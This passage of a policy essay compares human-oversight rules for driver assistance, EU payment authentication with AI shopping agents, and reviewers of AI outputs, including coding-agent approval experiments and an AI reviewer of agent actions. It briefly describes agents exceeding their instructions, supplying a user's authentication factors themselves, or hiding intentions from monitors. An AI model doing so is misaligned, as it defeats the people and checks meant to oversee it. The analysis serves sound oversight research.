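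Other governments nevertheless won some changes. The Swedish Transport Administration urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla’s self-driving software*). In November, RDW approved a change that cut the permitted excess from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 50 km/h, the maximum falls from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. Tesla has also renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving", but neither change requires anything more of the driver.

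Germany's transport minister supports rapid approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). His support matters because the committee's voting rules take population into account, and Germany has almost a fifth of the EU's people. The vote could take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

### The same maker in America

American carmakers certify their own cars. No federal standard sets out how a driver-assistance system must monitor the driver or when it must get the driver's confirmation. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate a system once it is on the road and press for a recall if it finds a safety defect.

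In 2018 Tesla's American cars began suggesting lane changes on motorways, and the driver had to confirm each one. In April 2019 Tesla let American drivers turn off the confirmation. European rules still required a deliberate action by the driver, and the UN amendments that allowed system-initiated lane changes on motorways took effect more than six years later.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system, in August 2021, after Teslas crashed into parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse by inattentive drivers. Tesla disagreed, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. The recall was a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored them from using the system.

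In April 2024 NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse by drivers. It also opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse part of the update. The recall had come 28 months after the first investigation began, and Tesla kept selling the cars during that time. A European authority may also need more than a year to review a system, but customers can't use the system during the review.

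ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* describes two investigations into FSD, one into cars that ran red lights and the other into failures to warn drivers when the cameras couldn't see well.

Without a mandate, American makers have had commercial reasons to ask less of drivers. In December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said FSD would let drivers text at the wheel depending on surrounding traffic, although most states ban texting while driving. Other makers also had weak safeguards. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, rated 14 driver-assistance systems from several makers on how well they kept drivers engaged. One criterion was that the driver must start or confirm each lane change. The institute rated 11 systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good.

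Lawsuits put some pressure on carmakers after a crash. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash that happened while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. A maker that requires constant attention can still blame the driver for not giving it, which limits how much the maker learns about its own design from such a case.

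### What the comparison shows about shielding

Tesla sells much the same cars on both continents, so this is closer to a controlled comparison than any available for banks or employers. It shows that requiring approval before sale can keep a feature off the market for years and make a manufacturer change a product it has already built. While the ban lasted, a rival whose cars required confirmation did not have to compete in Europe with a car that could legally change lanes without it, which is the strongest form of shielding.

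The comparison can't show that BMW gained from the rule. Its mirror-controlled lane change might have sold just as well against a car that didn't require confirmation, or drivers might not have cared about either feature. Tesla's European sales also depended on prices, Chinese competitors and opinions of Musk. Isolating the rule's effect would require comparing how many buyers chose each feature before and after September 2025, preferably for several makers.

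The comparison also does not show which system is safer, because roads, drivers and software versions differ between Europe and the United States. According to ETSC's letter, independent research has found no evidence that assisted driving of this kind is safer than the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) argues that people supervise a more capable system less well, and that monitoring reduces the problem without solving it. If that is right, replacing confirmation with stricter monitoring means relying on the driver's attention, which is harder to measure than a clear action.

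### Two factors, an amount and a payee

Payment law enforces confirmation more strictly, because the bank holds the money. Since 2019 European banks have had to use strong customer authentication for most electronic payments that the payer starts. The customer must supply two independent elements of different kinds, drawn from something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as her fingerprint).

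For a remote payment, the bank must also link the authentication to a specific amount and payee. The customer sees both, and her approval produces a code that works only for that payment. If someone changes the amount from 400 euros to 410, or substitutes another payee, the code fails.

There are several ways around the second step, which the current technical standard, a Commission regulation of 2018, sets out in detail:

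- A bank may skip authentication for a remote payment of up to 30 euros. It must ask again once the customer has spent more than 100 euros this way or made more than five such payments, whichever limit the bank uses.
- A customer who subscribes to something at a fixed price authenticates when she sets up the series, and later payments of the same amount to the same company can go through without her.
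- She can put a shop on a list of trusted payees at her bank.
- A payment company with little fraud may skip authentication for payments it considers low-risk. For card payments of up to 500 euros, its fraud rate can't exceed 0.01% of the value.

The rules also do not cover payments that the merchant starts under an earlier agreement, such as an electricity bill that varies from month to month.

These exceptions are optional, and skipping authentication can lose companies money, because customers generally don't bear the loss from a fraudulent payment if the bank didn't require authentication. Companies still have a strong reason to skip it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of shoppers give up when asked to authenticate, the shop's margin is 30%, and fraud without authentication costs 0.1% of sales. Asking would then cost the shop 1.5% of sales in lost profit, fifteen times the fraud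 it could prevent. Without the legal requirement, such a shop would choose to ask almost nobody.

### A kettle and a washing machine

Suppose the electrician gives an AI agent her card details and asks it to buy a 20-euro kettle and a 400-euro washing machine for her home. Ashurst, a law firm, reads the EU and British rules as requiring authentication when an agent initiates a payment on someone's behalf. The exemptions from this requirement don't depend on whether she or the agent picked the item.

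| Payment | What the bank may do today | What the electrician does |
|---|---|---|
| €20 kettle | Skip authentication | Nothing |
| Another €20 purchase, after the limit for small payments | Require two factors | Confirms €20 to the shop |
| €400 washing machine | Usually require two factors | Confirms €400 to the shop |
| €400 washing machine from a shop on her trusted list | Skip authentication | Nothing |
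| €400 charged under a genuine merchant mandate | Process the charge without two factors | Confirmed when she set up the mandate |

When buying the washing machine, an autonomous agent has to stop at the same point as an agent designed to ask. It can compare models, fill the basket and enter the address, but the payment doesn't go through until the electrician confirms it. The autonomous agent therefore loses much of its speed advantage on expensive purchases. The bank blocks the unconfirmed payment itself, so no inspector has to catch it. The limit on repeated small payments also stops the agent from spending 400 euros on twenty kettles without confirmation.

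However, the amount of a payment does not reliably show whether the agent needs help. She may have named the model of washing machine she wants but not said whether she wants an electric kettle or a stovetop one. The law still requires a confirmation for the washing machine and lets the agent guess about the kettle, and it gives no advantage to a vendor whose agent asks.

A proper check is also not always worth her time. If reading the description, delivery terms and reviews takes five minutes, it costs her 3.33 euros at the earlier rate of 40 euros an hour. If the agent buys a useless item 3% of the time, checking is worthwhile only for purchases above about 111 euros. The real threshold is higher because EU consumers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days. The rules now also serve as a check on an agent's choices, but they were designed to stop thieves, and a quick look at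 the amount and payee is often enough for that.

### Consent given in advance

Agents would be more useful if the electrician could approve a rule once instead of approving every purchase. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes this as a shift from a one-off instruction to an ongoing mandate, such as paying every supplier invoice that matches an approved order. In *Agentic Payments* (2026), the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, expects highly autonomous agents to choose the time and means of payment and to pay within a mandate without fresh human authorisation. It reports that such payments still have a small market share.

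The EU's new Payment Services Regulation would leave less room for this than agent vendors might want. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, but Parliament still has to vote on the text (Berryman (2026), *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Most of the rules would apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*.

A compromise text published earlier by the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the two factors and the link to an amount and payee. It exempts payments started by the payee only if they happen "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". According to the text, companies have abused the exceptions for merchant-initiated payments and telephone orders, and it defines both more narrowly.

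That definition excludes the electrician's payment for the washing machine, because she triggers it by telling an agent to buy the machine (Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*). The mandate would also have to go to the merchant, but she gave hers to the agent. Nor can a vendor solve the problem by having the agent order through a chat window and calling that a telephone order, since only offline orders would qualify (Berryman (2026), in *Chat and app orders are not MOTO*).

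A standing mandate to the merchant itself would still work. The electrician could authorise a supermarket to charge her for her weekly groceries, confirming with two factors when she set up the mandate online through her bank. This route could favour large marketplaces, because one mandate there might cover millions of products, while an agent that searches small shops would need her confirmation at each new one. The EU's banking authority will write new technical standards on exemptions, which may take account of risk, amount and recurrence. Those standards could allow agents more freedom without a change to the main law.

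Card networks and technology companies are building ways to record consent given in advance. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, lets a customer sign for an exact basket if she is present, or for a set of conditions if she isn't. For example, she might agree to buy any washing machine of a certain size for less than 400 euros. European law requires a link to a specific payee, which her signature can't provide if the conditions name no shop.

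EMVCo, the standards body owned by the large card networks, is developing a framework that would let banks and merchants see what a consumer authorised an agent to do (PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026)). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans rules covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Both efforts could make it easier to tell whether an agent exceeded its instructions, but neither settles how specific those instructions have to be.

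Vendors already offer both arrangements. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation* describes one service in which the user confirms each payment at checkout and another that pays automatically within limits on amount, category or place. Meta says shopping is the most common use of its Muse agent, with an average purchase of over $200 (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). In the EU, a payment of that size would normally need authentication.

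### Banks that shut agents out

Some banks have restricted outside agents without waiting for a rule on delegated consent. Royal Bank of Canada decided in October to block third-party personal agents from directly accessing its online banking, citing fraud risks (PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026)). American banks are also restricting agents they haven't approved, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *94 Prozent wollen Banktransaktionen von KI-Agenten selbst freigeben* (2026).

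A block of this kind shuts out even agents that ask before every transfer, so it favors the bank's own assistant over any outside vendor's. European banks have less freedom to block agents, because EU law requires them to give licensed payment services access to customers' accounts. They can require an agent's vendor to use such a service instead of the customer's password, and the customer still has to authenticate the payments she starts.

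IT Finanzmagazin reports that 94% of Europeans want to approve agents' bank transactions themselves. If they act on that preference, there will be a market for agents that ask for approval, even without legal protection. But stating a preference in a survey takes little effort, and many of the same people may turn on automatic payment after repeatedly confirming routine purchases.

### What a confirmation proves

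Payment authentication must be linked to the amount and payee, but it need not be linked to the product. If a shopper's agent chooses a tumble dryer instead of another product at the same price from the same shop, the payment still passes the check. The payment record can show that the shopper supplied the right two factors at 14:32 to pay that shop 400 euros, but not that she noticed the agent had chosen a dryer.

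It may not even show that she was there. If the two factors are a password and a code sent by text message, an agent with access to both can supply them itself. A fingerprint is better evidence of her presence, but it doesn't show that she was paying attention. Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity* reports a warning from the International Monetary Fund that agents expose gaps in authentication methods that depend on explicit human action.

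Under the present European directive, a record that someone used a card or banking app isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. The new rules would also require a bank to refund a fraudulent payment unless it could show that it had monitored the transaction for fraud. As Berryman (2026) puts it in *The monitoring you have to prove*, a customer who passes an authentication check has proved only that she answered it. The change is a useful response to criminals who talk people into confirming payments, because the bank couldn't rely on the confirmation alone. It wouldn't help a customer whose AI agent bought the wrong machine by mistake, because no fraud was involved.

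Driver monitoring has a similar limit. A steering-wheel force sensor can register a weight as a hand, and some drivers have used weights to silence the warnings. A camera provides much better evidence because it can establish that the driver's eyes point at the road, but people sometimes look straight at a cyclist without noticing her. Driver monitoring does at least continue throughout the journey, whereas the bank checks once, for a few seconds.

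A payment app could improve on this by borrowing the idea behind the wing-mirror glance. BMW's driver confirms by doing part of the safety check, so it is harder to confirm without checking. Before sending the electrician to the bank, an agent could show her pictures of the washing machine and the dryer side by side and ask her to choose between them. If this took 20 seconds, it would cost 22 cents of her time. Shops would probably resist, because for every additional 1% of customers who gave up, they would lose an average of 1.20 euros in profit per 400-euro order at the earlier margin. Neither the present payment rules nor the Council's text requires such a question.

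## How well human reviewers catch machine errors

Researchers can measure how well reviewers catch machine errors by giving them outputs that contain known errors. In different experiments, reviewers have caught from fewer than one in seven of the errors to about two thirds. Approval logs, review times and override rates show that a person responded to a machine, but not how many of its errors that person would have caught.

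### Knee scans and mammograms

In a randomised crossover study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in the same 200 knee MRI scans twice, two weeks apart. They worked alone in one round and saw an AI system's diagnosis, with a confidence level, in the other. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. The researchers counted an error as automation bias if the clinician diagnosed the scan correctly alone but followed a wrong AI diagnosis in the other round. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites this result as the kind of failure that Article 14 of the EU AI Act anticipates.

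The clinicians made 8,000 diagnoses with AI help and got 290 wrong. Automation bias caused 132 of those errors, so the 45.5% is a share of the clinicians' errors, not of the AI's. The AI's diagnosis was wrong in about 9% of the 8,000 cases, and the clinicians still reached the right answer in about two thirds of those. With the AI's help, they also corrected 833 mistakes they had made alone, more than six times as many as automation bias caused.

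| Clinicians | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Seconds per scan alone | Seconds per scan with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports medicine experts | 96.5% | 98.2% | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Sports medicine trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% | 14.9 | 10.3 |
| Other orthopaedic clinicians | 79.0% | 95.5% | 16.1 | 8.9 |

Any minimum review time has to suit the task. An expert needed less than nine seconds to read a scan properly, less than the bank's clerk spends on a loan. A loan file takes longer because the officer has to compare several documents and perhaps call the applicant.

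Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the system completely. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians still denied that the system had misled them. A warning on the screen is therefore a weak way to keep overseers aware of automation bias, even if it satisfies the wording of Article 14.

Radiologists did much worse in a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced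 ones. (The match with the other 45.5% is a coincidence.)

The two studies differ in too many ways to say exactly why their results are so different. The knee clinicians had seen the system fail and knew how confident to be in each diagnosis, while the radiologists had just watched theirs succeed ten times in a row. Most people who review a good system at work are more like the radiologists, because they see long runs of correct outputs.

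### Recommendations that discriminate

Reviewers can also fail to correct a machine they don't trust much. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment run for the European Commission with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if the people they picked had done well.

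About a third of the professionals chose without AI help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals seldom followed either the fair AI or the generic, discriminatory one, and they followed both equally often. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. The generic AI still changed the results. Professionals who chose alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI didn't remove the bias based on nationality.

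Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The experiment shows that a reviewer can distrust a system and still be swayed by it. A small, consistent influence is hard to notice in 12 choices but adds up over thousands. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, therefore recommends both guidance on when to override the system and monitoring of outcomes.

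The stakes were only a few euros, and a real recruiter knows more about applicants than six characteristics. But in follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so overrides could be less likely in a workplace than in the laboratory.

### When two are better than one

The best summary of the earlier research is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Its measure of effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

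| People and AI together, compared with | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone, creating text or images | +0.19 (may be chance) |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

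Two examples show the pattern in the last two rows. People identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine, which would mean that the reviewers who most need a system's help are the least able to correct it.

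The results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages predict little about a particular workplace. The knee study was an exception to the pattern: the AI was correct about 91% of the time and the general orthopaedic clinicians 79%, but together they reached 95.5%.

Explanations of the output, which vendors often offer as a remedy for automation bias, made no significant difference in the meta-analysis, and neither did stated confidence. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a similar result from a study led by Sarah Jabbour. Deliberately biased medical-imaging AI cut clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them.

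Newer work has begun to fill two gaps in this evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, or on theory without data. Most experiments also tested single decisions, whereas someone supervising an AI agent may have to approve hundreds of actions a day.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

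Developers of coding agents, which write and run software, have the best data on repeated approvals because they can record every request. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users by default to approve each action. An earlier count by Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of the requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that this had risen to 97%. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Plans are easier to judge than technical commands and users see fewer of them, although plans may also be wrong more often.

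An approval rate of 97% could be reasonable if nearly all the commands were safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment to find out what users would miss. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%).

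As the testers tired, they refused fewer of the dangerous commands, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They refused only six commands that the automated check would have allowed. The check alone would have stopped 937 commands, and using both would have stopped 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most approvals with the automated check, which lets customers use its agent for longer. It supports the experiment with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and careless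 users may have chosen differently from careful ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step (human in the loop) to watching and stepping in when needed (human on the loop).

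This interpretation is plausible, but an interruption doesn't prevent harm if it comes too late. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Careless users may also have given up on the product before their 750th session, or caused damage that the interruption rate doesn't reflect.

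### What an override rate leaves open

Public bodies have override records too. The Polish job-centre advisers changed the algorithm's choice in fewer than 1% of cases. Their workload and their managers' attitude to overrides suggest that the rate was low because advisers approved choices without properly reviewing them, which the rate alone could not show.

A little algebra shows why. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and f the share of correct outputs that they reject by mistake. The override rate is then

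o = ed + (1 − e)f

An override rate alone does not show what share of errors reviewers catch. Suppose advisers overrode 0.6% of the outputs and never rejected a correct one. They caught every error if the algorithm was wrong in 0.6% of cases, but only 3% of the errors if it was wrong in 20% of cases.

| Setting | Share of outputs that people rejected | What they caught |
|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | About 7% | About two thirds of wrong diagnoses |
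| Hiring and lending experiment | About 45%, where the grades differed clearly | Did not prevent discrimination |
| Coding agent | 3% of real requests | 13.6% of planted dangerous commands |

The middle row shows that a high override rate can also mislead. A regulator who saw professionals reject nearly half of a system's recommendations might conclude that oversight was working well, even though many of the overrides replaced a better choice with a worse one. Similarly, the high approval rate among doctors in the Texas part of Medicare's pilot doesn't show how many of their own decisions were right.

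### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and argued that most had a basic flaw. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote his description of "an uninterrogated assumption: that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". Green's argument has two steps:

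- People can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing a wrong output and knowing when to override it.
- The policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can adopt a bad system because a person will check it, then blame that person when it causes harm.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify its use of an algorithm before deploying it, and to show with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval. An agency that couldn't show that oversight worked couldn't use human review to justify the system.

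The first step of the argument is broader than the evidence supports. The knee clinicians caught most of the machine's errors, and The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child-welfare experts who corrected erroneous advice. It also describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and with an explanation of the algorithm. Some people can oversee some systems, but a job description isn't enough to tell who can oversee which system.

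That makes the proposal more convincing than the general claim behind it. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly recommended human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the particular case. Bauer points out that regulators can observe whether a company assigned and trained an overseer, but that this is a poor guide to whether the overseer can catch an error.

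The bank could get this kind of proof by giving its loan officers 100 files with known errors. At ten minutes each, the test would cost about €667, less than 1% of what the bank spends each year on reviewing doubtful files, and would measure the officers' detection rate to within roughly ten percentage points. However, one test before deployment wouldn't be enough. The coding testers got worse within a single session, and people who know they are in a trial may try harder than they will during routine work a year later.

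Green wrote about government agencies, and a private lender can't hold a public vote on its software. But a bank supervisor could do much the same job by asking for the test results before the bank relied on its reviewers as a safeguard.

### Arrangements that help

There is less evidence on remedies than on the problem. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* examined earlier reviews of the field and found that they mostly recommended measures against bias without evaluating how well those measures worked. Four measures have enough evidence to compare.

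"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they can accept an answer, for example by having a reviewer record a judgement before seeing the machine's output. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the poorest ratings to the designs that helped most. Adding them may therefore make a vendor's product safer but less popular with customers.

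The knee study recorded what each clinician thought without the AI, so it can be used to estimate the possible gain from judging first. In about 18% of cases, either the clinician or the AI was right and the other was wrong. If a second expert had reviewed those cases and always chosen correctly, the error rate would have fallen from 3.6% to about 2.1%. But no expert is always right, and the clinicians would have lost most of the time saved by using the AI. Judging first makes most sense where errors have serious consequences and reviews are short.

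Planting known errors in reviewers' ordinary work directly measures how many they catch, and may also keep them alert. However, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted defects can overstate how well people detect natural ones, perhaps because an invented error is easier to see than a plausible one. People also miss rare targets more often than common ones. In a 2005 experiment, people searching images for hidden objects missed 7% of them when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. An employer that plants an error in every tenth file may therefore measure better performance than its staff achieve when errors are rare.

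Workload limits would address fatigue, but the coding experiment suggests they can't do much by themselves. Even testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session approved it about 83% of the time. Ending every session before fatigue set in would have raised detection from 13.6% to 17% at best. Workload limits should help more where rested reviewers perform well.

Selective escalation, the remaining measure, reduces the number of reviews and makes each one more likely to lead to a correction. In the bank example, an officer who sees only doubtful files finds something to correct in one out of five, compared with about one out of 26 for an officer who reads every file.

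*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a system of this kind. In a sample of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, the agent carried out 9,280 inside a restricted environment where it could do little damage. The other 720 would previously have required a person's approval. A second AI agent reviewed them and denied seven. The coding agent found a safer alternative for four of those, and stopped and asked the user about the other three.

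A user who gets three questions instead of 720 can take each one seriously, but she never sees the 713 actions that the reviewing agent approved. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewing agent caught 90.3% of invented cases where an agent exceeded its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee security and shouldn't count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

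Agents can also stop on their own initiative to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and that on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. This is encouraging for designs that favor escalation to humans, although Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

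How well a system chooses which cases to escalate has direct consequences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two products with almost the same accuracy scores. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At a bank with 100,000 decisions a year, the first product would require 9,600 more reviews, which would cost about €64,000. A buyer who compared only the accuracy scores would miss this difference.

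Selection can fail unnoticed because nobody reviews the errors that the system doesn't flag. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) adds that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on appointing competent ones. Auditing a random sample of the unflagged outputs addresses this problem. *Counting the Bandages* suggests completing about 3/q audits without finding an error before claiming that review is unnecessary, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. If the true rate were q, a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. For a limit of 1%, the bank would need to audit 300 files without finding an error, which would cost about €2,000.

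A system can also withhold advice that is likely to mislead. The knee researchers estimated from their existing answers that hiding the AI's less reliable diagnoses would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%, but they didn't test this on clinicians. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated the same idea for several medical predictions in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*. Withholding poor predictions helped when the person performed better than the AI, but showing every prediction was preferable when the AI performed better.

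### When a reviewer makes the result worse

That last result points to a serious objection to human oversight, which is that as systems improve, more of the outputs that people override will have been right. The meta-analysis found a medium-sized loss in performance where the AI was better than people alone, and AI has improved a great deal since those experiments. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) conclude that clinicians do more harm by ignoring the AI's good advice than by following its bad advice.

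The earlier algebra shows when the objection applies. If all errors are equally costly, a reviewer improves accuracy only by catching more errors than they introduce (ed > (1 − e)f). The clinicians in the knee study caught about 67% of the AI's errors and wrongly changed about 0.7% of its correct diagnoses. At those rates, their review would improve accuracy as long as the AI's error rate stayed above about 1%. The real threshold is probably higher, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

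Selective escalation weakens the objection because it raises the error rate among the cases that people review. An AI that is wrong in 1% of all cases may be wrong in 20% of those it flags, and a competent reviewer can still improve on its answers in the flagged cases. The objection is much stronger against a rule that requires a person to approve every output.

Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy. In the Commission's experiment, the discriminatory lending model predicted applicants' behaviour correctly 91.7% of the time and the fair one 84.5%. A bank that cared only about accuracy would have chosen the discriminatory model, which used gender and nationality. Someone has to decide that a less accurate model is preferable and take responsibility for that decision.

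Oversight also lets people contest a decision. *Better together* notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked human intervention to fairness, including in *SCHUFA*. Most experiments give the reviewer and the machine the same information, so they can't measure what a reviewer learns from the person affected, as the loan officer does by calling the electrician.

This reply supports review by someone who can listen, investigate and change the result, but not review by the clerk. If a bank gives the clerk ten seconds to read a refusal and then holds the clerk responsible for it, the electrician still can't contest the decision effectively, and the clerk is blamed for an error few people would have caught in that time. Review on request can support accountability and let applicants contest decisions at much lower cost, as long as they know about it and the officer who reopens the file is free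 to reach a different decision.

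## Where the rules protect systems that ask, and where they produce signatures

A bank can cheaply test whether its loan officers catch planted errors, but none of the main oversight rules requires such a test. Regulators usually have to judge from indirect evidence whether a person really reviewed a decision. The table compares the evidence available to them under each rule.

| Rule | What brings in the person | Before or after the act | What an inspector can observe | Sanction | Evidence of real review |
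|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision that no exception covers, or a request for review | Before, or after on request | Time stamps, reviewers' powers, how often decisions follow a score | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | Poor where courts have looked, as with Uber |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer's own choice to step in | Either | Controls on screen, training records, logs | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | None before December 2027 |
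| US bank guidance on models | Validation, and any limits the validator sets | Before launch, then at intervals | Nearly everything, including staff | None for ignoring the guidance, but action over unsafe practice | Mostly confidential |
| California's health insurance law | A possible denial on medical grounds | Before | Time stamps, patient files, the software | Optional penalty for each failure | Little so far, though doctors in Medicare's Texas pilot often disagreed with the first stage |
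| New York City's hiring law | Nothing, but a recruiter's role can exempt the tool | Neither | Published audits, if there are any | Up to $1,500 per violation | None, because audits don't measure it |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A decision to restrict or close an account | Before | Written reasons, case files | Correction or compensation | Too early, as most countries missed the deadline |
| UN rules on driver assistance | Inattention, and some manoeuvres | Before the manoeuvre, or throughout the drive | Sample cars, before sale | No approval, no sale | Good on where the driver looks, weak on attention |
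| EU payment authentication | Most online payments | Before | A code tied to the amount and payee | The payment fails | Shows a response but not a check |

Eight rules are too few for statistical analysis, and authorities have hardly begun to enforce some of them. Even so, the table is evidence against some simple explanations of what makes human review more than a signature.

Requiring a human check before an action helps systems that ask for approval, because competing autonomous systems have to stop for it too. But the requirement doesn't ensure that the check is careful. Cigna's doctors signed each denial before it took effect, and they took 1.2 seconds. Large fines don't ensure careful review either. The GDPR has the highest maximum fine in the table, yet the Amsterdam court found Uber's reviews close to symbolic. American bank examiners are best placed to see what reviewers do, but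 they have the weakest formal sanction for a bank that departs from the guidance.

Inspectors don't need to catch each breach of the rules for payments and cars, because the product won't act until the person does. This guarantees a response, but it may be only a glance or a tap.

Real review seems to depend more on whether the reviewer can get information the software didn't have. The loan officer can phone the electrician, but Uber's reviewers saw a fraud signal and never spoke to the driver. Money matters too, because a lender loses interest payments by refusing a good borrower, but an insurer can gain from a wrong denial. Few of the rules deal with this directly, although the Platform Work Directive protects reviewers who override the software.

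A rule can therefore protect systems that ask for approval even if it doesn't make people answer carefully. An autonomous shopping agent has to stop at the checkout, but the customer may still confirm without reading. This is enough to protect a vendor whose agent always stops there from rivals that would skip the step, though it does little for a customer who ends up with the wrong washing machine.

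### The case for a common floor

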